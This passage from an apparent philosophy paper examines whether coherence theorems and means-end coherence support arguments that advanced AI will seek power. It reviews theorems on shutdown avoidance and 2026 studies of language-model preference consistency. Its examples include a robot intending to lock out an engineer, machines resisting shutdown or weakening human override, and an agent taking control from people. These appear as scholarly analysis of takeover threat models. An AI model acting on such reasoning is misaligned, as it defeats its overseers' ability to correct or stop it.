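Bales shows that the same method can explain away apparent money pumps. The fruit trader may want a quince at ten o'clock, a pear at eleven and an apple at noon, and value each at more than a penny. In that case it has bought three things it wanted, and nobody has exploited it. Broome warned that transitivity could become vacuous if options are described finely, and this is an extreme case of such description. Bales concludes that we learn nothing from hearing that a system maximises expected utility until we restrict the utilities it could have, and probably its probabilities too.

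To show how little the theorem implies by itself, Shah also considers a universe without chance, in which an AI system can predict everything that will happen. If the argument for AI risk is sound, it should work there too. But the system would have no use for probabilities, so most of the axioms would be irrelevant, and the theorem would require little more than transitive preferences. It is hard to believe that a machine would want to take over the world simply because it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. Shah does think that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he argues that the reasons for expecting this come from facts about people and how they build AI, not from the mathematics.

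Some defenders of the coherence argument point out that developers who use reinforcement learning often score a system on the results it achieves, and that a system that runs in circles will score poorly. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will end up with a twitching superintelligence. But scoring works by giving the system a reason to care about outcomes, which is the assumption Shah says the argument needs.

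We can also restrict the utilities by deciding in advance what counts as a resource. If we assume that a bacterium needs food and has limited energy for finding it, the claim that it searches efficiently could turn out to be false. Shah agrees that the theorems have content in cases like this. He objects only to applying them to an AI system about which we know nothing except that it is intelligent.

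In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Grace finds Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals, which she tries to identify. She accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but replies that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 for the morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 bought.

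We could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But suppose the assistant internally prefers both better memberships and saving money, and weighs these preferences differently from one choice to the next. It would then be in conflict with itself and would have the incentive to reform, however its behaviour looked from outside. Grace expects reform to settle the weights and make the assistant better at buying gym memberships. It would be very strange if the assistant instead came to value that exact series of purchases for its own sake.

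This reply is plausible for systems with identifiable preferences inside them, but it is hard to say what counts as such a preference. Grace suggests that an internal feature might count if it tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. That is partly a test of behaviour, so we need a way to tell which outcomes a system's actions favour. Unless we have a reason to exclude the trivial utility functions, we can again use them to describe what the system favours.

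### Ends without a utility function

Minimal constitutivism offers such a reason, at least on the interpretive route. If a being has an end only when it mostly does what it believes will serve that end, we can't ascribe ends as freely as we can ascribe utilities using Shah's construction. If the robot had the end of making its particular series of twitches, we would expect it to recharge its battery before the power ran out, and to pull free if someone held its arm. It does neither, because its motors just follow the list.

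The same test applies to the fruit trader. If it wants a quince at ten o'clock, it should look for one then, even when nobody offers a trade. If it only accepts what it is offered, we have much less reason to think its taste in fruit changes by the hour.

Someone could extend the robot's utility function to cover the new situations, so that when a person holds its arm, the robot gets a point for whatever it does next, even if that is nothing. The robot would still maximise its utility, but it would never do one thing for the sake of another, so it would lack the means-end structure that the Anscombean and interpretive routes both require of an agent. A minimal constitutivist can therefore refuse to count a list of everything a system does as a description of its ends.

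With this restriction, calling something an agent is informative, but it does not imply that the agent satisfies the axioms. Nadia violates completeness and Tom violates independence, yet both have recognisable ends. The constitutivist has given us a reason to expect agents to be goal-directed in the ordinary sense that they adjust what they do to bring about certain results, which requires much less than maximising.

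It also doesn't show which goals a system has. A robot that delivers one parcel and then switches itself off passes the test just as well as one that tries to cover the planet with paperclips. Some harmless machines, such as Dennett's thermostats, may pass too. Shah observes that many people who know little about computers predict their laptops' behavior best by supposing that the laptops have goals, but that doesn't make the laptops dangerous.

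Bales considers a similar move away from the formal model. Expected-utility theory is informative only if we have substantive knowledge of the goals advanced systems are likely to have. We might get some of this knowledge by studying present training methods, if future systems are built on them, or from an argument that successful agents tend to have simple goals. But once we know a system's goals, we may learn more about its behaviour from them than from the mathematics. The important questions may be whether advanced AI will be goal-directed and instrumentally rational in some broad sense, and which goals it will have.

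Bales thinks this suggestion has some merit, but he doesn't want to abandon expected-utility theory altogether. He would use it alongside informal ideas about goals, game theory for interactions between people and machines, and perhaps models from cognitive science, treating each as limited evidence about a technology that doesn't yet exist. Minimal constitutivism is one of these informal ideas. If goal-directedness in this broad sense is enough to make power useful, a defender of the risk argument could drop premise (4) and try to argue directly from means-end coherence to power-seeking.

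## How much instrumental convergence needs only means-end coherence

Without premise (4), the argument would be much simpler, but it would use "means" in two senses. The argument would be that agents take the means to their ends, that power is a means to most ends, and that most agents will therefore seek power. Means-end coherence requires agents to intend the means they believe necessary, but power is usually only useful, not necessary.

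### Necessary and useful means

Bostrom's convergence thesis is about what would help an agent, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise calls an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve it. Many things are useful in this sense. Maya would be more likely to reach Lisbon if she had another £10,000 in the bank and a friend at the airline. But her intention to go can be coherent even if she has neither and doesn't try to get them.

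Survival is more plausibly necessary. The delivery robot can deliver a parcel tomorrow only if it is still working then. Ordinarily it doesn't have to intend anything about its survival, because it will keep working anyway. But suppose an engineer is about to switch it off for good, and the robot believes it will deliver the parcel only if it now intends to lock her out. Means-end coherence then requires the robot either to intend to lock her out or to give up its intention to deliver the parcel, and it allows either.

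The second option is also a problem for Bostrom's claim that agents will protect their present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require this, because abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to it. I think they are right when the agent abandons the goal itself, but letting someone else change it is different. The robot can coherently drop the end of delivering its parcels. But if it keeps that end, and believes that the parcels will arrive only if it intends to stop the engineer from rewriting its goals, it can't coherently ignore her.

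### Three outcomes

Even so, means-end coherence can sometimes require an agent to keep its options open. Suppose a machine can bring about one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and we know so little about its goals that we treat all six possible rankings of them as equally likely. One path leads only to A. The other lets the machine choose between B and C later. The machine knows where each path leads, and no outcome depends on chance.

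If the machine's end is to bring about the outcome it ranks highest, the open path is necessary whenever that outcome is B or C. B or C ranks highest in four of the six rankings, so the probability that the open path is necessary is 2/3. The calculation depends only on the ranking, not on how much the machine prefers its top outcome to the others.

Now suppose the machine would accept either of its top two outcomes. The open path is then necessary only if A comes last, which has a probability of 1/3. In the other four rankings, both paths can lead to an acceptable outcome. The closed path is never necessary, since at least one of B and C must be in the top two, so there is still some bias towards the open path.

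With more outcomes, the result depends heavily on how demanding the end is. Suppose there are *n* outcomes, the closed path leads to only one of them, and any of the machine's top *k* outcomes would achieve its end. The open path is then necessary with probability (*n* − *k*)/*n*. With 100 outcomes, that probability is 99 per cent if only the best outcome achieves the end, 50 per cent if any in the top half does, and 5 per cent if any but the worst five does.

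A machine that will accept only the best outcome already has an unusual end. Minimal constitutivism does not require agents to intend whatever they rank highest, and an agent may have no highest-ranked outcome. Nadia, for example, ranks neither the orchestra nor the better-paid version of the school job above the other.

### Adding chance

Suppose the open path now carries a 10 per cent risk of a fourth outcome, D, and otherwise leaves the machine free to choose between B and C. The machine ranks B first, then A, then C, and D last. It can have either A for certain or a 90 per cent chance of B and a 10 per cent chance of D.

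The ranking doesn't determine which path the agent should take. If B has a utility of 1 and D a utility of 0, the open path has an expected utility of 0.9. An expected-utility maximiser will then take the open path if A's utility is 0.8 and the closed path if A's utility is 0.95, although the ranking is the same in both cases.

Machines with other attitudes to risk may choose differently. Suppose A's utility is 0.85, so a maximiser takes the open path. A machine as cautious as Tom, which squares the probability of doing better, values that path at only 0.9² = 0.81 and chooses A. A machine that cares only about avoiding the worst outcome will take A whatever the utilities are. One that cares only about its chance of the best outcome would take the open path even if it led to D 99 times out of 100. All of these machines can be means-end coherent. Means-end coherence requires a machine that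 already intends B to take the open path or give up B, but it doesn't determine how much risk to accept.

Chance can also turn a necessary means into a merely useful one. Suppose the delivery robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time with one battery and 99 per cent of the time with two. It can leave the second battery behind without being incoherent, because it doesn't believe it needs two. To predict that it will take the second battery, we need a further principle, such as that agents prefer a higher chance of getting what they want if they give up nothing for it. This principle is much weaker than expected-utility theory, and even Tom accepts it.

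Acquiring most resources has some drawback, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines an action's instrumental value by whether it improves the expected outcome, which depends on drawbacks, constraints and the available alternatives. If the robot could get a second battery only by taking it from a neighbour's wheelchair, then to judge whether taking it had instrumental value, we would need to know how much the robot cares about the neighbour as well as about the extra four percentage points.

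### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney investigates how much we can predict about an agent if we assume that it maximises expected utility but know almost nothing about its goals. The agent moves through a decision tree. At some points it chooses a branch, at others the branch is random, with known probabilities, and every route ends in an outcome. A plan for the whole tree gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. An agent's power at any point in the tree depends on the set of lotteries it can get from there.

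Tarsney then imagines an agent with a randomly generated utility function. The method of generating it must not favour any outcome in advance or exclude any range of utilities, and it must give zero probability to agents that value all outcomes equally. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if the agent, choosing between two positions, is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

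Whether power is convergent depends on how we define it:

| One position gives more power than another if | Strongest result |
|---|---|
| it offers every lottery the other offers, and more (inclusion) | strictly convergent |
| it extends the other's lotteries in every direction (interiority) | absolutely convergent |
| inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | weakly convergent |
| interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | strictly convergent |

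The three-outcome example shows why relabelling matters. The closed path leads to A, which the open path does not offer, so the open path's outcomes do not include the closed path's. But if we swap the labels A and B, the closed path leads to B, which the open path does offer. Tarsney's random agent would take the open path with probability 2/3.

In other cases the extra options make no difference. Suppose one position gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while another offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second position has more power after relabelling the outcomes, but an agent will choose that position only if it prefers the second outcome to the first. A random agent is as likely to have that preference as the opposite one.

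Several of the goals on Bostrom's list fit these definitions fairly well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, which it could usually have obtained by surviving and doing nothing. An agent that gains free information can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may expand the set of lotteries available to an agent in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation. Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so positions will rarely be related by inclusion or interiority.

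Part of this argument holds without expected utility. When one position extends another in every direction, an agent can always improve on its best lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tom would want to do that too, so he would also choose the more powerful position if he could stick to his plans. But Tarsney adds that a maximiser will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain this kind of power, and that requires continuity. The robot that refuses any risk of injuring a pedestrian would not risk such an injury to gain power, however small the risk.

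### Where power cannot rank the options

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can both cover every pair and predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and get an equal chance of the other two. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/5 and each of the others 1/5.

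An agent that is easy to please might give two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. It prefers to rule out the bad outcome, because that gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. It prefers to make its favourite more likely, because that gives it an expected utility of 3/5 rather than 1/2. So we can't say which position agents will tend to choose without knowing something about which kinds of goals are common.

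This matters less if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goals are, no position has higher expected utility, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. But if future AI systems exist among many others of comparable strength, and seeking power is risky and closes off attractive alternatives, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of rather little use in predicting what they will do.

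An agent can have power in this sense without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to one another, power is at least partly competitive, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking it involves disempowering others.

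### Having power and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow shares Thorstad's worry about inferring what an agent will do from what would help it, and stresses the drawbacks and risks of pursuing power. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and probably fail. If a superintelligent agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

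Like Tarsney, Gallow considers agents with random desires. Gallow finds that they are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires, and give them more choices later, but finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive improvement, new technology or resources. A "bias" here can be quite small. If an agent has ten options, an 11 per cent probability of choosing one of them would count as a bias towards it.

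The bias against chance depends on expected utility, because a risky option's expected utility is an average over its possible outcomes, and such an average is seldom the highest value among several options. The bias towards later choices appears in the three-outcome example, which has three plans: take A, keep the options open and take B, or keep them open and take C. If each plan is equally likely to be best, the machine has a 2/3 chance of starting by keeping its options open. In an online discussion, Gallow notes that these two biases can conflict, because plans that involve seeking power are more numerous but also tend to leave more to chance. Gallow describes the assumption about instrumental rationality as "just standard expected utility theory", so the results do not show what means-end coherence would do by itself.

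Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, the account must specify a baseline for comparison. Using doing nothing as the baseline fails in some cases. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

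Sharadin's solution is to compare one action with another. If the dean and the head of department would each give Artie the job, but the president would reject him, then writing to the dean promotes his goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the head of department. The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until we name the alternative. Hoarding resources may get you your milk sooner than doing nothing, but not sooner than going straight to the shop. Sharadin concludes that neither this account of promotion nor its main rival supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion.

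I think this objection is more damaging to Bostrom's informal argument than to Tarsney's, which concerns expected-utility maximisers that compare all their options anyway. An argument from means-end coherence avoids the objection because an agent that believes a means is necessary for its end expects to fail without it, whatever else it does, so we don't need to choose a baseline. But far fewer things are necessary for an agent's ends than are helpful to them.

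### Theorems about shutdown

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem on power-seeking, which Thorstad examines in detail. Their agents move between a finite number of states, receive a reward in each, and maximise the total, with later rewards counting for less. These assumptions are more specific than maximising expected utility. The theorem implies that moving to a region with more options tends to be optimal, in the sense that at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favour it as favour moving to a region with fewer. Since an agent that is shut down can only stay shut down, most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

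Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. The theorem might help explain why people could not switch off a machine that was already trying to take over, but it does not show that a machine would try to take over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that their agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but offer little argument for this.

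Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. We can change the three-outcome example in the same way. Suppose that A is being shut down, and we replace it with four outcomes in which the machine counts one, two, three or four sheep for ever. Four of the six outcomes are now on the closed path. If every ranking is equally likely, there is a 2/3 probability that the machine must take the closed path to reach its best outcome. A sensible machine would presumably regard the four sheep-counting outcomes as much the same, but then we can't treat its ranking of them as random. So even the argument that needs only a ranking depends on how we count outcomes.

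A further problem is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values placed on these two acts would produce a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would allow many more rearrangements that produce a criminal. But the number of such rearrangements does not make Thorstad any more likely to have been a criminal. A defender can fairly reply that we understand human upbringing much better than we understand how to give a machine good values, but that reply relies on the difficulty of training, not on counting rearrangements.

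In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses two later theorems. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have worked perfectly in training. In new situations, most of these functions may favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible, because agents learn about features that situations share. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one.

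Elliott Thornley's theorem is closer to what the simpler argument needs, because it does not assume full expected-utility maximisation. It concerns an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it. Thornley assumes that the agent has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, prefers higher chances of better results, and predicts its own later choices. He also assumes a weakened form of independence and that the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. These assumptions still go well beyond means-end coherence.

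Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what the agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request might convince a machine that carrying on would be dangerous, or the machine might care about doing what people ask. Thornley's result would then not imply that the machine would resist. This reply requires the machine to have some concern for people, but the risk argument would require it to have very little.

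Thornley himself has proposed agents that have no preference between histories of different lengths, and so no reason to prolong their lives. Such an agent can still be good at collecting coins in whatever time it has. Thorstad objects that it may perform badly when a longer life would be useful, but it need not be means-end incoherent. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a machine humans can override should expect to achieve less of almost any goal it regards as settled, so it has an incentive to weaken their power to override it. Clark explicitly assumes all four axioms of expected-utility theory and accepts that the argument does not cover agents with incomplete preferences, like Thornley's.

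### What has to be added

A direct argument from means-end coherence to power-seeking is possible if we describe the agent more fully:

1. The agent intends E.
2. It believes that it will achieve E only if it now intends to take control from people.
3. It keeps both the intention and the belief.
4. It is means-end coherent.
5. So it intends to take control from people.

This argument is valid and doesn't rely on utilities. But minimal constitutivism provides only premise (4), and only if agents are understood to be mostly coherent.

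For (1) and (2) to be true together, the end must be far-reaching. An agent can fetch milk or deliver a parcel without controlling anyone. An agent that intends to turn all the metal on Earth into paperclips would probably need to control people, because they would try to stop it. Ends with no upper limit are less clear. If an agent just intends to make a lot of paperclips, more power is useful but never necessary, so we again need some principle about maximising.

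The agent must also know about the opportunity. A system that has never considered taking control, or doesn't realise that people will interfere, lacks the kind of belief described in (2), so it could be perfectly coherent without trying to take control or prevent interference.

The machine must also think that it has a real prospect of success. If a weak machine believes that it can achieve E only by taking control, and that it can't take control, the natural response is to give up E. If it thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of success, means-end coherence doesn't determine whether it should keep trying. Tarsney says that it would be most interesting to know how likely a random agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure is costly, but leaves the calculation to future research. The calculation would need assumptions about the agent's utilities as well as the risks.

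Finally, (3) is less likely to be true if the agent has other ends. Thorstad argues that defenders of instrumental convergence have to consider all of an agent's final goals and how it weighs them, because survival might serve one goal and conflict with another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises scenarios in which one overriding goal determines everything an agent does, and argues that having many values helps intelligent agents cope with an unpredictable world. If a machine intends E, intends never to harm people, and believes that E requires harming them, consistency of intentions requires it to change something. But giving up E would be just as coherent as giving up the intention never to harm people.

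## How coherent trained AI systems are

A means-end coherent machine will try to take control from people only if it has a far-reaching end and keeps it. Whether any existing machine has such an end is an empirical question, and in 2026 several teams published relevant measurements of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Most of these studies test whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes, as the axioms of expected-utility theory require. A model could fail every such test and still take the means to its ends. One study is much more relevant to the constitutive claim, because it tests whether models do better work when the reward is an outcome they rank highly.

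### Choices between investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report some of the most favourable results. They gave twelve models menus of investments, each described only by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary. One option might offer a 5 per cent return with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The model had to reply with a single token, such as "A" or "B".

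A language model gives a score to every token it could produce next, and converts the scores into probabilities. If *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and τ is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

Economists use the same formula to model people who choose by utility plus random noise, so Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities. This is possible for any single prompt, just as Shah could always find a utility function for his twitching robot. The claim tells us something only if the same utilities explain a model's choices across many prompts, and the tests check whether they do.

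The models' rankings of investments were almost perfectly transitive. The models also preferred more return for the same risk, and responded smoothly to gradual changes in either. They did worse when the menu changed in ways that should not matter. Moving an option to a different position could change its score. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

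If A's score exceeds B's by 1 at a temperature of 1, the model picks A over B about 73 per cent of the time. If adding a useless third option reduces the gap to 0.5, A gets only about 62 per cent of the choices that go to A or B. The model still prefers A, and a shift of this size would reverse its preference only if the original gap had been less than 0.5. Buchanan and Foster accordingly find that a model's preferences change in strength but stay in a fairly stable order.

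Some of these tests share names with the axioms but measure something else. The test for completeness checks whether the model answers with one of the labels on the menu. Nadia, who could not rank a school against an orchestra, would pass by naming either job. The test for continuity checks for smooth responses, whereas the axiom requires a willingness to risk the worst outcome for a good enough chance of the best. The study also tests the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom that Tom broke with his lottery tickets. Of the four axioms, the study therefore directly tests only transitivity.

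### Choices between moral violations

Transitivity holds up less well in Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models (GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama) which of two moral violations was worse. Each violation broke one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or avoiding physical harm. The researchers used examples at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in total, which they compared with three standards:

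| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| For every pair, the model follows one fixed ranking at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| For every pair, it follows one fixed ranking at least nine times in ten | 8 of 60 |
| Its choices could come from drawing at random among several transitive rankings | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the nine-in-ten standard in 6. DeepSeek's choices followed a single ranking in 9 sets but didn't meet the nine-in-ten standard in any.

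When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. At one level of severity, physical harm moved from the worst violation in Grok's ranking to the second least bad. Different examples might reasonably lead to different rankings, since one betrayal can be worse than another, but a ranking that depends on which option comes first is much harder to defend.

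Researchers often average a model's answers over different wordings and orders before they analyse them. This can create a ranking that was not there. Suppose a model compares three violations, *x*, *y* and *z*, with these probabilities of judging the first in each pair worse:

| | *x* over *y* | *y* over *z* | *x* over *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Reversed order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
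| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the original order, the model usually picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*. In the reversed order, it usually makes the opposite choice in each pair. Averaging the two orders still ranks *x* first, *y* second, and *z* third. Something similar happened in the real data. After averaging, four of the five models had transitive rankings, all with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the sets it came from.

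Combining choices from several sessions may also have produced some of the consistency that Davidson found in his human subjects.

### Several rankings in one model

A model might instead make circular choices because it has several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) defend this idea in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven models four tasks, each with 50 items to compare in pairs. In the two factual tasks, the models judged which of two cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, the models chose the funnier of two jokes and decided which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers varied the wording, the order and the labels of the options.

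They first tested the usual assumption that a model has one ranking and departs from it only through random noise. If the noise is independent for each item, the choices must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because A and C are further apart in the ranking than either of the other pairs.

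The models violated this condition more than independent noise could explain in nearly all combinations of model and task. The result persisted when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

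Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of several rankings. It often predicted answers they had not used to fit it better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings varied from 1 to almost 5, although tests on artificial data showed that the method becomes less reliable at five. For the car dilemmas, the number was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B.

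The explanation does not cover 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. In these, the method found only one ranking, even though the violations were generally too large for one ranking with independent noise. Something else must have produced those violations. Chawla and colleagues mention two possibilities, that the noise may not be independent and that a model may compare items in several respects at once. The models were also inconsistent about city populations and half-lives, so not all of the inconsistency is about values, and some may just be ignorance.

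### Why the verdicts differ

These studies disagree partly because they use different standards. In the example with probabilities of 70 and 80 per cent, suppose the model picks A over C 75 per cent of the time. It violates strong stochastic transitivity, but more than half the time it still chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. It therefore passes a test of whether its majority choices are transitive, but fails a test of whether one ranking with independent noise explains the exact frequencies.

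A model's coherence also depends on the options it is comparing. Investments described by two numbers, risk and return, are easy to rank, since any fixed rule for trading one against the other will produce a transitive order. No rule is as obvious for comparing disloyalty with unfairness, or one joke with another. A model could therefore be very consistent about money but very inconsistent about morality.

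The two less favourable studies' findings on whether models draw on several rankings can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets were compatible with a mixture of rankings, whereas Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often predict better than one ranking. But a theory can predict better than its rival and still be strictly false. The difference may also come partly from method, since Chawla and colleagues collected answers under four wordings and both orders, and Wasson and colleagues found that choices fit a mixture much more easily after averaging.

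Another difference is whether a model can reason before it answers. Buchanan and Foster's models had to choose in a single token, and Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off. Tak and colleagues found that models complied with the axioms more often when they could write out their reasoning first. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure payment. This gives some support to premise (4), since it suggests that training a model to reason can bring it closer to maximising.

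But the same model stopped gambling altogether when prompted to be afraid, even when the gamble was worth much more on average. It also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance, which is hard to explain as maximising expected utility. A coherent optimiser is supposed to keep one set of goals across situations, but this model's attitude to risk changed with a few words in the prompt.

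All four studies test the axioms, not the constitutive claim. A model can say that disloyalty is worse than unfairness without intending to prevent disloyalty, and without that intention there are no means for it to neglect. The results are also hard to interpret as evidence about the axioms, because the models generally had to choose. If Nadia had to name a job every time someone asked, her answers could look circular or random even though her preferences only have gaps. Circular strict preferences would expose a model to the fruit trader's losses, but Thornley argues that gaps need not.

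### Whether models act on their rankings

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects how well it works. They used DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies.

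For each model and area, the researchers fitted one utility ranking, leaving out 5 per cent of the pairs. The rankings predicted the omitted choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4 per cent and a minimum of 88.9 per cent for any model and area. Some of these predictions were probably easy, because outcomes differed in how many lives they saved as well as whose, and the models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group. Still, results like this lead people to say that language models have coherent values.

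The models then entered competitions to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on what went wrong in an incident, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of each prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries in both orders, without knowing which outcome went with which, and decided by majority vote.

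There were 8,400 comparisons, 75 for each combination of model, task and area. Excluding ties, the entries written for highly ranked outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Win rates for individual tasks ranged from 47.9 per cent for translation to 53.8 per cent for grant summaries. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

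This might only mean that the models couldn't improve their writing or that the judges couldn't tell. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made other changes to the prompts:

| First version compared with second | Wins for first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome / low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Highly ranked outcome / care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
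| Strong urging to do well / no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer / "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome / no outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging the models to do well reliably improved their entries in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect it. The children's hospital test used the prompts on which urging had improved the entries, but offering a highly ranked outcome instead brought no improvement. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not change this null result. Offering a harmful outcome made the entries worse, which suggests that the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

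Larger differences in utility did not reliably raise the success rate either. When the researchers divided the pairs into ten groups by the size of the difference, the group with the largest differences had the highest success rate, 57.3 per cent. But the rate did not rise steadily across the other groups, and the overall trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose a model has the end of saving 1,000 people. It believes that the sponsor will save them only if its essay wins, and that its essay will win only if it now intends to do its best. Means-end coherence then requires the model to intend to do its best or give up the end. If the models' rankings gave them ends like this, we would expect them to write better essays for the outcomes they rank highest.

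The experiment does not show that the models were in this situation. Tom prefers £5m to £1m without intending to win £5m, and a model that prefers saving 1,000 people to saving one may not intend to save anybody. A model might also doubt that the sponsor exists, or expect to win with an ordinary effort. Even the successful prompts may have worked without giving the models a stronger motive. When the researchers urged the models to do well, the incident reports became about 66 words longer and used more unusual words, so the urging may have acted partly as a request for a more elaborate style.

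The measurement also has limits. Of the 8,400 comparisons, 3,865 were decided and the rest were ties. All the judges were language models, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models available because of the cost. They accept that a model might act on its preferences in other settings. They also describe research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

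*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another mismatch, in economic games. It estimates models' preferences from direct questions and uses them to predict the results of each game's last round, when players no longer have to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models won for themselves.

A minimal constitutivist could interpret Zhou and Ackerman's result in two ways. The models may have the ends but fail to take the means, which would make them often means-end incoherent, or they may never have had the ends. The interpretive route favours the second interpretation, for the same reason that Maya's friends, after she had gone ten years without a passport, stopped believing she intended to go to Lisbon. On that interpretation, the experiment isn't evidence against premise (1), because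 a model can't neglect the means to an end it doesn't have.

Both interpretations make it harder to infer danger from consistent answers. Some models rank outcomes in ways their developers did not intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. If a model never does anything for the sake of such a ranking, it will not seize power for its sake either. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for models that only write text when asked. It is less reassuring for models with the authority to make decisions, because a model that allocates medical aid could favour one nationality simply by answering the question of who should get it.

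### Consistency across attempts

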